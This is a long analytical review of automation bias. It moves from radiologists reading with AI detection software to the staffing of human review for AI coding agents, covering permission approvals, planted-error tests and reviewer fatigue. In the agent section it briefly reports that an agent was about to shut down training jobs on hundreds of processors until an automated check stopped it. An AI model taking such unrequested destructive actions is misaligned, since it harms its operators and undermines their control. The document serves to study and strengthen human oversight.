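| Process | Test cases read without the software | Software's misses, read with it on |
|---|---|---|
| Learned trust | No change | Reader catches fewer |
| Loss of skill | Reader gets worse | Reader catches fewer |
| Skill never acquired | Trainee does worse than earlier trainees at the same stage | Trainee catches fewer than they did |

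A hospital could also keep a running score of routine colonoscopies done without the software, a method called *cumulative summation* that Okumura and colleagues used. In a simple version, an endoscopist with an expected detection rate of 28 per cent gains 0.72 points for each examination that finds an adenoma and loses 0.28 for each that does not. The total stays near zero if the rate doesn't change. If the true rate drops to 22 per cent, the total falls by about six points per 100 examinations. That decline would be hard to spot at first, because chance alone typically moves the total by four or five points over the same number. After 400 examinations, the expected fall is 24 points and the typical chance movement is about nine. The Polish endoscopists averaged only about 42 unaided examinations each before the software arrived, far too few to judge any one of them.

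Breast screening finds too few cancers for such a score to work quickly, so a programme would have to use sets of old mammograms with known results. But readers who know they are taking a test may search more carefully than usual, which would hide the kind of lapse in attention that Budzyń and colleagues suspected. To detect such lapses, the programme would also need to turn the software off on some ordinary working days and pool the results of many readers.

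## Reading order, prompts, explanations and second readers

A hospital may have little choice about who its readers are, but it can decide when they see the software's output, how it is displayed and who checks the result. Several changes to these arrangements make readers less likely to accept a false alarm. There is much less evidence that any of them keeps readers, junior or senior, from overlooking abnormalities that the software missed.

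### Recording an answer first

One option is to hide the software's output until readers have recorded their own decision, so that its marks can't cut their search short. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the marks and the mammogram appeared together.

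Readers who answer before seeing the software's output can still abandon a correct answer afterwards. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* compared physicians' readings before and after they saw the output. It includes an X-ray on which a physician correctly reported a cancer, then withdrew the finding because the software had missed it. In Pesapane's experiment in Milan, answering first seemed to do little to reduce the influence of wrong suggestions. Answering first may also not close the gap between juniors and seniors. Everyone answered first in the radiography experiment, yet wrong feedback appeared to reduce students' accuracy by about twice as much as that of qualified radiographers.

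Readers can be unsure of the answer they record, and a little reassurance from the software may be enough to reverse it. Readers can also anchor on their first answer. Someone who has committed to "no recall" may be slow to change it when the software correctly marks a tumour, and the programme then loses some of the software's benefit.

A stricter rule would let the software's output add recalls but never cancel them. The Aberdeen service did something close to this by reviewing only the software's extra suspicions. Under this rule, a miss by the software cannot change a recorded decision, whatever the reader's experience. Aberdeen needed about 122 extra reviews for each additional cancer detected. The rule also prevents the software from helping readers to clear healthy women, as it seems to have done in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. And a reader who knows that the software will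 check the case later may search less carefully the first time, which no order of display can prevent.

### How much to mark, and when

Lowering the score threshold at which software places a mark makes it miss fewer cancers but mark more healthy women's images. Suppose that, among 100,000 women of whom 600 have cancer, a lower threshold cuts the software's misses from 60 to 30 and adds marks to the images of another 10,000 healthy women. The change causes 100 needless recalls if the marks lead a specialist to recall one in 100 of those healthy women, and 500 if they lead a trainee to recall five in 100. The software marks the same 30 extra cancers for both readers, some of which they would have found anyway.

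These recall rates are invented, but in the brain-scan experiment false alarms did sway residents much more than they swayed neuroradiologists. A low threshold therefore probably suits specialists better than trainees. It may still distract specialists, since radiologists in Zheng's study missed more unmarked abnormalities when the display had more false marks.

Software can also keep its marks hidden until the reader asks about a particular spot. The reader then searches the image alone and uses the software only to help judge what they find. This means the software can no longer point out a tumour the reader has overlooked. If the reader asks about a tumour the software has also missed, no mark appears, just when the reader is unsure. Experienced readers might ask less often, because they relied less on prompts in a study by Hupse and colleagues that Kunar and Watson cite.

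A more recent kind of display fills in the report itself. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight readers in Aachen reported on the same 35 chest X-rays three times. They first typed free text, then completed a structured template, and finally corrected a template that an AI had filled in. The four novices had reported an average of 75 chest X-rays before the study, and the four non-novices about 4,500. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by *kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

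| Readers | Measure | Free text | Template | AI-prefilled template |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Novices | Kappa | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Non-novices | Kappa | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Novices | Seconds per X-ray | 114 | 51 | 31 |
| Non-novices | Seconds per X-ray | 62 | 24 | 19 |
| Novices | Seconds looking at the X-ray | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Non-novices | Seconds looking at the X-ray | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

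The prefilled report brought the novices level with the non-novices. It also seems to have changed how the novices worked, since their time looking at the X-ray fell by nearly half compared with the ordinary template, while the non-novices' time barely changed. The drop was not statistically significant with so few readers, and everyone used the prefilled template last, after seeing the images twice.

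The AI alone had a kappa of 0.81, so both groups must have overruled some correct suggestions. Khoobi and colleagues had described the AI to the readers as a work in progress, and six of the eight said they trusted it little. But there are no separate results for the incorrect suggestions. Overall agreement with the experts could have risen even if the novices accepted most of the AI's mistakes.

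Machine misses are a particular worry with this design because a missed finding appears in the report as "none", and the reader accepts the error by leaving the entry unchanged. The ordinary template had a similar weakness, since its entries were also set to "none" or "normal" until the reader changed them. The non-novices were still in training, with between 26 and 52 months' experience, so the experiment cannot show how prefilled reports would affect consultants.

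### Telling readers that the machine makes mistakes

A warning takes almost no effort to give. Kunar and Watson tested two versions of one in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training and had just learned to recognise a few tumours. The software marked 60 per cent of the cancers correctly, placed a mark only in the wrong spot for another 20 per cent, and left the remaining 20 per cent unmarked.

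The mild warning, that people were likely to miss cancers if they used the marks incorrectly, made no difference. The strong warning was that the marks were often wrong, and it ended with "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read the strong warning missed fewer of the cancers with a misplaced mark than people told to use the marks, and raised fewer false alarms on marked healthy images. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer had a clear effect on misses.

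Even the strong warning brought no significant improvement for cancers that had no marks. We might expect this if a warning makes people doubt the marks they see but doesn't make them search unmarked areas harder. This limitation is more serious in screening, because far fewer than one in ten cases there have cancer.

The warned group still benefited from correct marks, apparently because a red box is hard to ignore. The warning's effect may be smaller than it looks, because the comparison group had read a message praising the marks, which could have increased their reliance, and no group received neutral instructions. Kunar and Watson suggest that trainees might gain more from warnings than experienced radiologists, but they tested neither group. In Bahner's simulated control room, letting people experience an aid's misses during training worked much better than a warning.

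### Withholding the doubtful outputs

If wrong output misleads readers, the software could withhold output that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to them. Computer scientists call this *selective prediction*. Many evaluations of it are simulations, which assume that people who receive no prediction decide as they would have without the software.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

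Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each disease. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed all its scores. For the other 134, the researchers hid the scores they knew to be wrong, along with a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. These clinicians could not continue until they confirmed that the message did not mean the disease was absent.

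The table covers only decisions where the AI's score was wrong or hidden. A missed treatment means the clinician did not treat a disease the patient had.

| Measure | Alone | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Missed, clinicians who had used such tools | 35% | 38% | 37% |
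| Missed, clinicians who had not | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| Missed, physicians | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Missed, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 31% | 43% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores removed nearly all of the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed ones, so a withheld score had a different effect from having no AI. Clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, despite what they had confirmed. Or they may have thought more readily of the diseases with visible scores and overlooked the others.

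Familiarity with such tools appears to have helped. Withholding scores raised missed treatments by 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 among the 181 who had not. But nearly half of this 11-point difference comes from the two groups' different results when working alone, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians. Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for statistical significance because the groups were too small.

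Longer medical training seems to have helped only when the AI displayed a wrong score. Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. When the AI withheld the score, missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups. The radiology experiments also provide more evidence that seniority protects against errors the AI displays than that it protects against errors where the AI displays nothing.

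The experiment favoured selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. Real software can hide only the outputs it rates as uncertain. If it confidently gives a tumour a low score, the reader will still see that score.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation might help readers catch mistakes by showing what the software based its answer on. A *local* explanation covers the image being read, for example with a box or heatmap over the suspicious area. A *global* explanation covers how the software works in general, for example by showing a typical case of the disease for comparison.

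One experiment compared local and global explanations among 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most still in training. Each physician opened eight chest X-rays and, after opening each one, saw a diagnosis supposedly made by an AI. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed correctly 92.8 per cent of the time with a local explanation and 85.3 per cent with a global one. When it was wrong, they diagnosed correctly only 23.6 per cent of the time with a local explanation and 26.1 per cent with a global one.

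Nobody diagnosed these X-rays without advice, so the low scores don't measure how many errors the advice added. They do show that neither kind of explanation was enough to expose the mistakes. Physicians adopted the advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists if the AI stated low confidence and other physicians if it stated high confidence. Only one X-ray came with a false "normal", the closest thing to a machine miss, and 10 of the 48 physicians who saw it gave the right diagnosis.

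Heatmaps did better in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this trial, 113 American radiologists, with an average of 13.5 years' experience, looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8 per cent with the heatmap and 79.1 per cent without it.

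Yet the radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8 per cent of the AI's wrong outputs, while those without overruled 57.7 per cent. They did better overall because they accepted more of its correct outputs, 82.1 per cent against 72.4. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images. The heatmap therefore gained each radiologist about 4.4 correct answers on the images the AI got right and lost about 0.3 on the five it got wrong. If the AI had been wrong on half of the images and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the net gain would have been less than one answer.

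An explanation can improve average performance in this way without making anyone better at catching mistakes. The loss may be due to chance, as it rests on so few images. The benefit in this trial came entirely from clearing healthy people, since both groups detected 90.4 per cent of the X-rays with lesions. Senoner and colleagues still found a benefit after adjusting for the radiologists' years of experience, but that does not show whether juniors and seniors benefited equally.

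In the same paper, heatmaps did help factory workers catch the AI's mistakes when inspecting circuit boards. Of the 48 workers, those with heatmaps overruled 96.9 per cent of the AI's wrong outputs, and those without them overruled 86.4 per cent. The workers could easily check whether a highlighted part was defective, because they had a picture of a faultless board next to each one they inspected. A radiologist has no such picture of how the patient's lung would look if it were healthy.

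An explanation can also be accurate when the answer is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with an incorrect AI, and that error-filled explanations made people do worse when the AI was correct. A heatmap over a harmless scar, for example, would accurately show where the software found something and so make the false alarm more believable.

Some of the more favourable evidence does not show whether explanations protect readers from machine errors. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* gave participants only accurate advice, so they had no machine errors to accept. Of the seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, four found that explanations increased trust, but greater trust, though useful when the software is right,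 is harmful when it is wrong.

### A second reader after the machine

Another safeguard is to have a person review the machine's reading as if a colleague had made it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI acted as first readers and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists, with 3 to 18 years' experience, then reviewed every case and could accept, remove or add boxes. For each second reader, the researchers chose at random whether the first reading came from the AI or a person, and whether to reveal which.

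Final decisions were correct 80.8 per cent of the time when the AI read first and 85.0 per cent when a radiologist did. The AI produced many more false alarms (its specificity was 71.5 per cent, against 84.5 per cent for the radiologists) because the researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. At the cancer rate typical of screening, putting the AI first would have meant about 40 more recalls per 1,000 women.

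The second readers nevertheless handled the AI's opinions well. After allowing for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the removal of false alarms. Revealing that the first reader was an AI also raised the share of readings corrected by the second reader, from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent.

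Greater scepticism towards AI is one explanation, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 29 of its 46 false alarms on large, harmless calcifications but only 9 of 42 on benign masses. A human first reader would probably not have marked many of those calcifications.

Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the AI. Final sensitivity was 85.2 per cent with the AI first and 90.7 per cent with a radiologist first. If the second readers had kept those 13 marks, sensitivity with the AI first would have been about 92 per cent, so these dismissals can account for the whole gap.

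Second readers found misses harder to correct than false alarms. Across human and AI first readers, they removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. Some of those cancers were presumably faint, and the second readers may also have concentrated on the boxes. The experiment was too small to compare senior and junior second readers, though Sossavi and colleagues saw no strong differences between the four.

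A second reader who works independently cannot be misled by the first reader's boxes. Separate readings can also add detections, as in CADET II, where each of the two methods caught cancers that the other missed. But a second reader requires another full reading and creates more disagreements to settle. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, which Sossavi and colleagues cite, replacing one of two radiologists with an AI halved the number of independent human readings but increased arbitration by 38 per cent. The people who settled those disagreements also gave less weight to findings flagged by the AI than to those flagged by a radiologist, so they may have dismissed some cancers that the AI had caught.

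### When the disagreement stays on file

Readers may also behave differently if disagreeing with the software could later be held against them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to read 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. The researchers wrote the "AI" results themselves, including four deliberate misses and eight deliberate false alarms. Depending on the session, they told the radiologists that these results would be kept in the patient's file or deleted. In the last session, the display also drew a box around any area the AI labeled abnormal.

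The results for the 12 X-rays with wrong answers come from five radiologists. The researchers excluded a sixth, who had partly guessed the purpose of the experiment.

| AI result | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong output had a large effect in every session, raising the rate of misses by 18 to 30 percentage points. Deleting the result from the file had a much smaller effect. It reduced needless scans by 5.5 points, which was statistically significant, and misses by 6.3 points, which was not. With five radiologists, those differences amount to about two decisions out of 40 and one out of 20, respectively.

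The boxes seem to have reduced misses more, even though cancers the computer missed had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. The radiologists were also seeing the images for the fourth time by then, which may have helped just as much.

The readers in this experiment could not be sued. Bernstein and colleagues assume that in practice, radiologists will see agreeing with a recorded AI result as legally safer. A radiologist who wrongly overrules a mark leaves evidence that the software had found the cancer, while one who follows a false alarm has usually ordered only a needless scan. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer that the software missed too may also take reassurance from the file, which contains nothing to contradict the report.

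Deleting the results would remove some of this pressure, but the hospital could not then check how often its readers accept the software's mistakes. The hospital could instead keep the results in a separate audit record, but this would reassure readers only if they believed a court could not demand it. The five radiologists, who had between one and 14 years' experience, were too few to show whether seniority matters here. Legal pressure could well affect senior readers more, since they take final responsibility for the report. In the brain-scan experiment, some of the more experienced radiologists said they felt obliged to follow up findings they doubted.

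## Staffing the human review of AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program that takes a goal from a person and carries out the steps itself, such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. If a company asks a coding agent to add refunds to its billing system, the agent reads the existing code, writes a new function, tests it and reports that the job is done. A person usually remains responsible for the result, and the company has to decide who.

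The reviewer's job takes three forms, and one programmer may do all three in an afternoon. When *approving actions*, the reviewer sees each risky step before it happens and allows or refuses it. When *checking finished work*, they receive the completed code or report and accept it or send it back. When *watching for trouble*, they let the agent work and interrupt if something looks wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who watched agents operate ordinary screens and could approve or veto the agents' actions.

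Errors look different to someone approving an agent's commands than to someone checking its finished code. The approver sees the command that would delete the wrong folder, much as a radiologist sees a false mark. A billing function that ignores refunds may look normal to the person checking the code. That is closer to an abnormality the detection software failed to mark, because nothing on the screen points to the problem.

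### The argument from radiology

Someone who wanted to apply the radiology findings to agents might argue as follows:

1. Checking an agent is like reading mammograms with software. Most of the output is right, errors are rare but costly, and time is short.
2. In both jobs, people check less carefully when the machine raises no alarm or its output looks polished.
3. Experience protects people who review agents in the same way that it protects radiologists.
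4. Senior staff should therefore review agents.

Even if reviewing an agent's work were just like reading mammograms, the conclusion would be too broad. Senior readers seem to reject more false alarms than trainees do, but when the software misses a cancer that readers could find unaided, there is little evidence that senior readers are more likely to catch it. At best, the argument would support using senior staff to catch errors that appear in the agent's output.

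### How alike the tasks are

The comparison works best when people approve an agent's actions. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless. Developers may face dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work, and a mistake can be expensive. At Anthropic, an automated check once stopped an agent that was about to shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

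Checking an agent's finished work differs from reading mammograms in how hard it is to form an independent opinion. A radiologist can form one in about a minute by reading the images without the software. A reviewer of a long piece of agent work could often do so only by repeating the whole job. There may then be no unaided performance to compare with, so nobody can calculate an excess error rate.

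Reviewers can often check part of an agent's work without redoing all of it. They can run a program on an example whose answer they know, or ask the agent why it made a particular choice. Radiologists using the ImageChecker could not ask it why it had marked a particular area.

An agent's omissions are also harder to find. A tumour that the software leaves unmarked is still somewhere on the four images, if it is visible at all, but when an agent leaves out a step, there may be no faulty line to see. The reviewer has to remember that the step was necessary or check the work against each requirement in the instructions.

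The reviewer may also be less able than the machine. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave several agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. They initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations.

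The experts recognised their mistakes once someone pointed them out, so they were still useful as judges. But a company that let their first answers overrule the agent would have replaced correct work with errors.

Suppose an agent gets 98 of 100 calculations right, and a reviewer catches half of its mistakes but wrongly rejects one correct answer in 20. The reviewer fixes one answer and spoils about five. If the reviewer's answer is always final, accuracy falls from 98 to about 94 per cent. This is the same net-effect calculation as for radiologists, except that here the human corrects the machine. If a rejection only triggers a second look, the false rejections take time but don't lower accuracy.

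### Passing tests and polished output

In the experiment closest to the radiology studies, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the supplied tests on two, and on the other two passed the tests but contained a *silent defect*. In one billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

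Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a recorded outcome. The table shows what happened with the other 43.

| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---:|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
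| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Some may have read the faulty line without leaving a trace in the logs. Even so, the main problem seems to have been how they searched. Radiologists, by contrast, probably looked at many of the tumours that they and the software both missed. Code reviewers may therefore need help deciding what to test, such as a list of requirements that the supplied tests do not cover.

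Participants rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they left a defect in place, so a manager could not have found the bad reviews by asking people how sure they were.

These results fit the idea that people check less when there is no alarm, but they do not prove it. No group worked without the supplied tests, so we cannot tell how many defects participants would have found without that reassurance. The effect of task order is more suggestive. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if it is right, one task with correct code was enough to make participants less careful.

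The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the display and how accountable people are. One of its examples is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one.

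As the safety report notes, the extra work made people accept more of the wrong figures. It also made them reject fewer of the correct ones, so they were less likely to object to any figure, right or wrong. Accuracy was slightly higher in this group, at 68 per cent against 66, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. Whether the effect is harmful depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong figure than to reject a correct one.

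These participants were online workers with no stake in the figures, and nobody checked the tables without a suggestion. Professionals may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of this bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. But the radiologists in the mammography experiments were also experts doing familiar work, and wrong output affected them strongly, so expertise alone does not rule out automation bias.

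Reviewers also change how they work as they get used to an agent. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they did so particularly during complex tasks.

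Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible use of their attention. But a user who no longer approves each step has to interrupt to correct anything, so a higher rate of interruption does not mean that they catch more errors. The agent asked for approval of every action by default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's own account, raises the possibility that some users simply changed a setting they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

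### Which kinds of experience help

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated their programming skill higher fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. The experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the figures for those groups amount to two defects out of 12 and eight out of 14.

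This result looks more encouraging than the evidence on radiologists, because these defects resemble machine misses. But nobody in the experiment did the tasks without the agent, just as the radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment always saw a suggested category, so it doesn't show whether the beginners would have written equally faulty code themselves. The skilled programmers were better at finding defects, which is what an employer wants, but they may not have been less influenced by the agent.

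The study's participants were between 19 and 35 years old and were not senior staff. The study measured how well they thought they could program, so it provides little evidence about the effect of 20 years in the job. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so, as with radiologists, having used such tools before is a poor reason to choose someone.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, each randomly labelled as written by a junior or a very senior engineer, and with or without AI. Engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior colleague had written it. The AI label made no detectable difference. Senior reviewers were not significantly less influenced by the author's grade than junior reviewers were.

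The study measured opinions of the code, so it does not show who would have found the most bugs. But it gives employers a reason to worry about agent-written code submitted under a senior engineer's name. Hiding the name until the reviewer has finished would be an easy precaution.

Experience might also help by making people more sceptical. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers with at least five years' experience rated working with AI clearly worse than working without it, while newer programmers rated the two about the same. Beck and colleagues found that people with less favourable views of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Together, these results suggest that experienced programmers might catch more errors, but nobody measured experience and error detection in the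 same people. Hiring sceptics would also bring an employer little benefit if the agent were right 98 per cent of the time and the sceptics kept rejecting good work.

The case for senior reviewers is therefore weak as a general rule. Employers can reasonably prefer people who are good at the work the agent does, and senior staff often are. But there is little direct evidence that considering years of service as well helps an employer choose reviewers once it has measured that skill.

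### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not require reviewers to be senior. Article 14, which covers human oversight, applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay alert to automation bias, a term the article uses.

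Awareness is a modest safeguard, since even a strong warning did not clearly help untrained volunteers find the cancers that CAD had left unmarked.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The need for authority may favour senior staff, since a junior employee might hesitate to stop a system that a director wants to keep running. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum number of years of experience or a test that overseers must pass. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts deciding when not to use AI output among Article 14's key requirements. An employer could measure this ability by giving overseers output that is known to be wrong.

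For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles double reading in breast screening. The law does not require anyone to check whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate start on 2 August 2028.

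### Five staffing choices

The evidence suggests five ways to staff the review of agents. The table labels each one "supported" if experiments with people checking AI output point toward it, "plausible" if the case for it rests mainly on radiology or general reasoning, and "untested" if there is no good evidence on whether it works for people who review agents.

| Choice | Standing | Main gap in the evidence |
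|---|---|---|
| Match reviewers to the kind of error feared | Supported | How far skill with one kind of error carries over to another |
| Limit each reviewer's load | Supported | Where to set the limit |
| Choose reviewers by their results on planted errors | Plausible | Whether the results predict how many real errors people catch |
| Pair people whose mistakes differ | Plausible | Whether such pairs do better than other pairs at checking agents |
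| Keep some work unaided | Untested | Whether it preserves the skills that reviewers need |

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A *planted error* is a mistake that an employer deliberately puts into an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Judging reviewers is hard partly because nobody usually knows how many errors they let through, and planted errors solve this problem. Teachers have tried something similar in ordinary coursework. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) covers 2,636 sessions in which students worked with AI-written code. The researchers had added small bugs to some of the code, and the students received feedback to help them learn to review it.

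A short test measures a reviewer's miss rate only roughly. If a reviewer misses four of 20 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 6 per cent would miss four or more about one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 44 per cent would miss four or fewer about as often. A test with more planted errors would give a narrower interval.

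| Planted errors | Missed | 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 4 | 6% to 44% |
| 50 | 10 | 10% to 34% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |

Comparing reviewers is even harder. Suppose one reviewer misses four of 20 errors and another misses eight. If both had a true miss rate of 30 per cent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. If they instead missed 20 and 40 of 100 errors, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000.

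Picking the top scorer makes luck more important. If ten reviewers all truly miss 20 per cent of errors and each takes a test containing 20 errors, there is about an even chance that the best of them will miss no more than one, and the employer would wrongly think that reviewer exceptional. As with radiologists, it is safer to choose people by their scores on one half of the test and check the choice against their scores on the other half.

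An employer can collect more data by planting errors in everyday work. If a reviewer checks 100 items a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, they will see 20 planted errors in two working weeks and 100 in ten. This also tests them under normal conditions, where errors are rare and they do not know which items are part of the test. If the reviewer misses a planted error, someone must remove it before it does harm.

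The employer also has to count false rejections, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Someone should check the answer key too, because a wrong key would penalise the best reviewers. The physics experts in *TheoPhysEval* made subtle mistakes in problems they had supplied themselves.

To find out whether the agent is misleading a reviewer, the employer would also need to know how well the reviewer does without it. That may be practical to test for a short calculation but not for a week's work. The reason a reviewer missed an error matters less for hiring, since an error that reaches a customer does the same damage whether the reviewer trusted the agent too much or could never have found it.

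Planted errors may also help people improve, as an aid's deliberate misses did in the control-room experiments. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants were about as likely as before to make extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often.

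### Matching people to errors

The errors in a test should resemble the ones the employer fears. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82 per cent of figures with a mistyped digit or similar slip and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31 per cent of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. A reviewer could do very well on a test full of typing mistakes and still be unsuitable for checking a company's climate report.

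A bank that fears an agent will misapply a lending rule should test potential reviewers on lending rules, and will probably do better with someone who knows them than with a more senior programmer. The radiology evidence gives little reason to assume that a reviewer who is good at recognising dangerous commands before approving them will also be good at noticing what is missing from finished work.

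Even errors of the same kind vary a lot in difficulty. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 75 per cent of the silent defects in one task and 8 per cent in another. A fair comparison of reviewers must use the same errors, or sets that an earlier group found equally hard.

### How much one person can review

Some of the clearest direct evidence is on the effect of workload. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

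The dangerous command was displayed in full, so it is the kind of error experienced radiologists are relatively good at rejecting. Most of the testers apparently did not examine it properly. They may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who clicked fastest may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Still, a drop of this size is a good reason not to make one person approve hundreds of routine actions.

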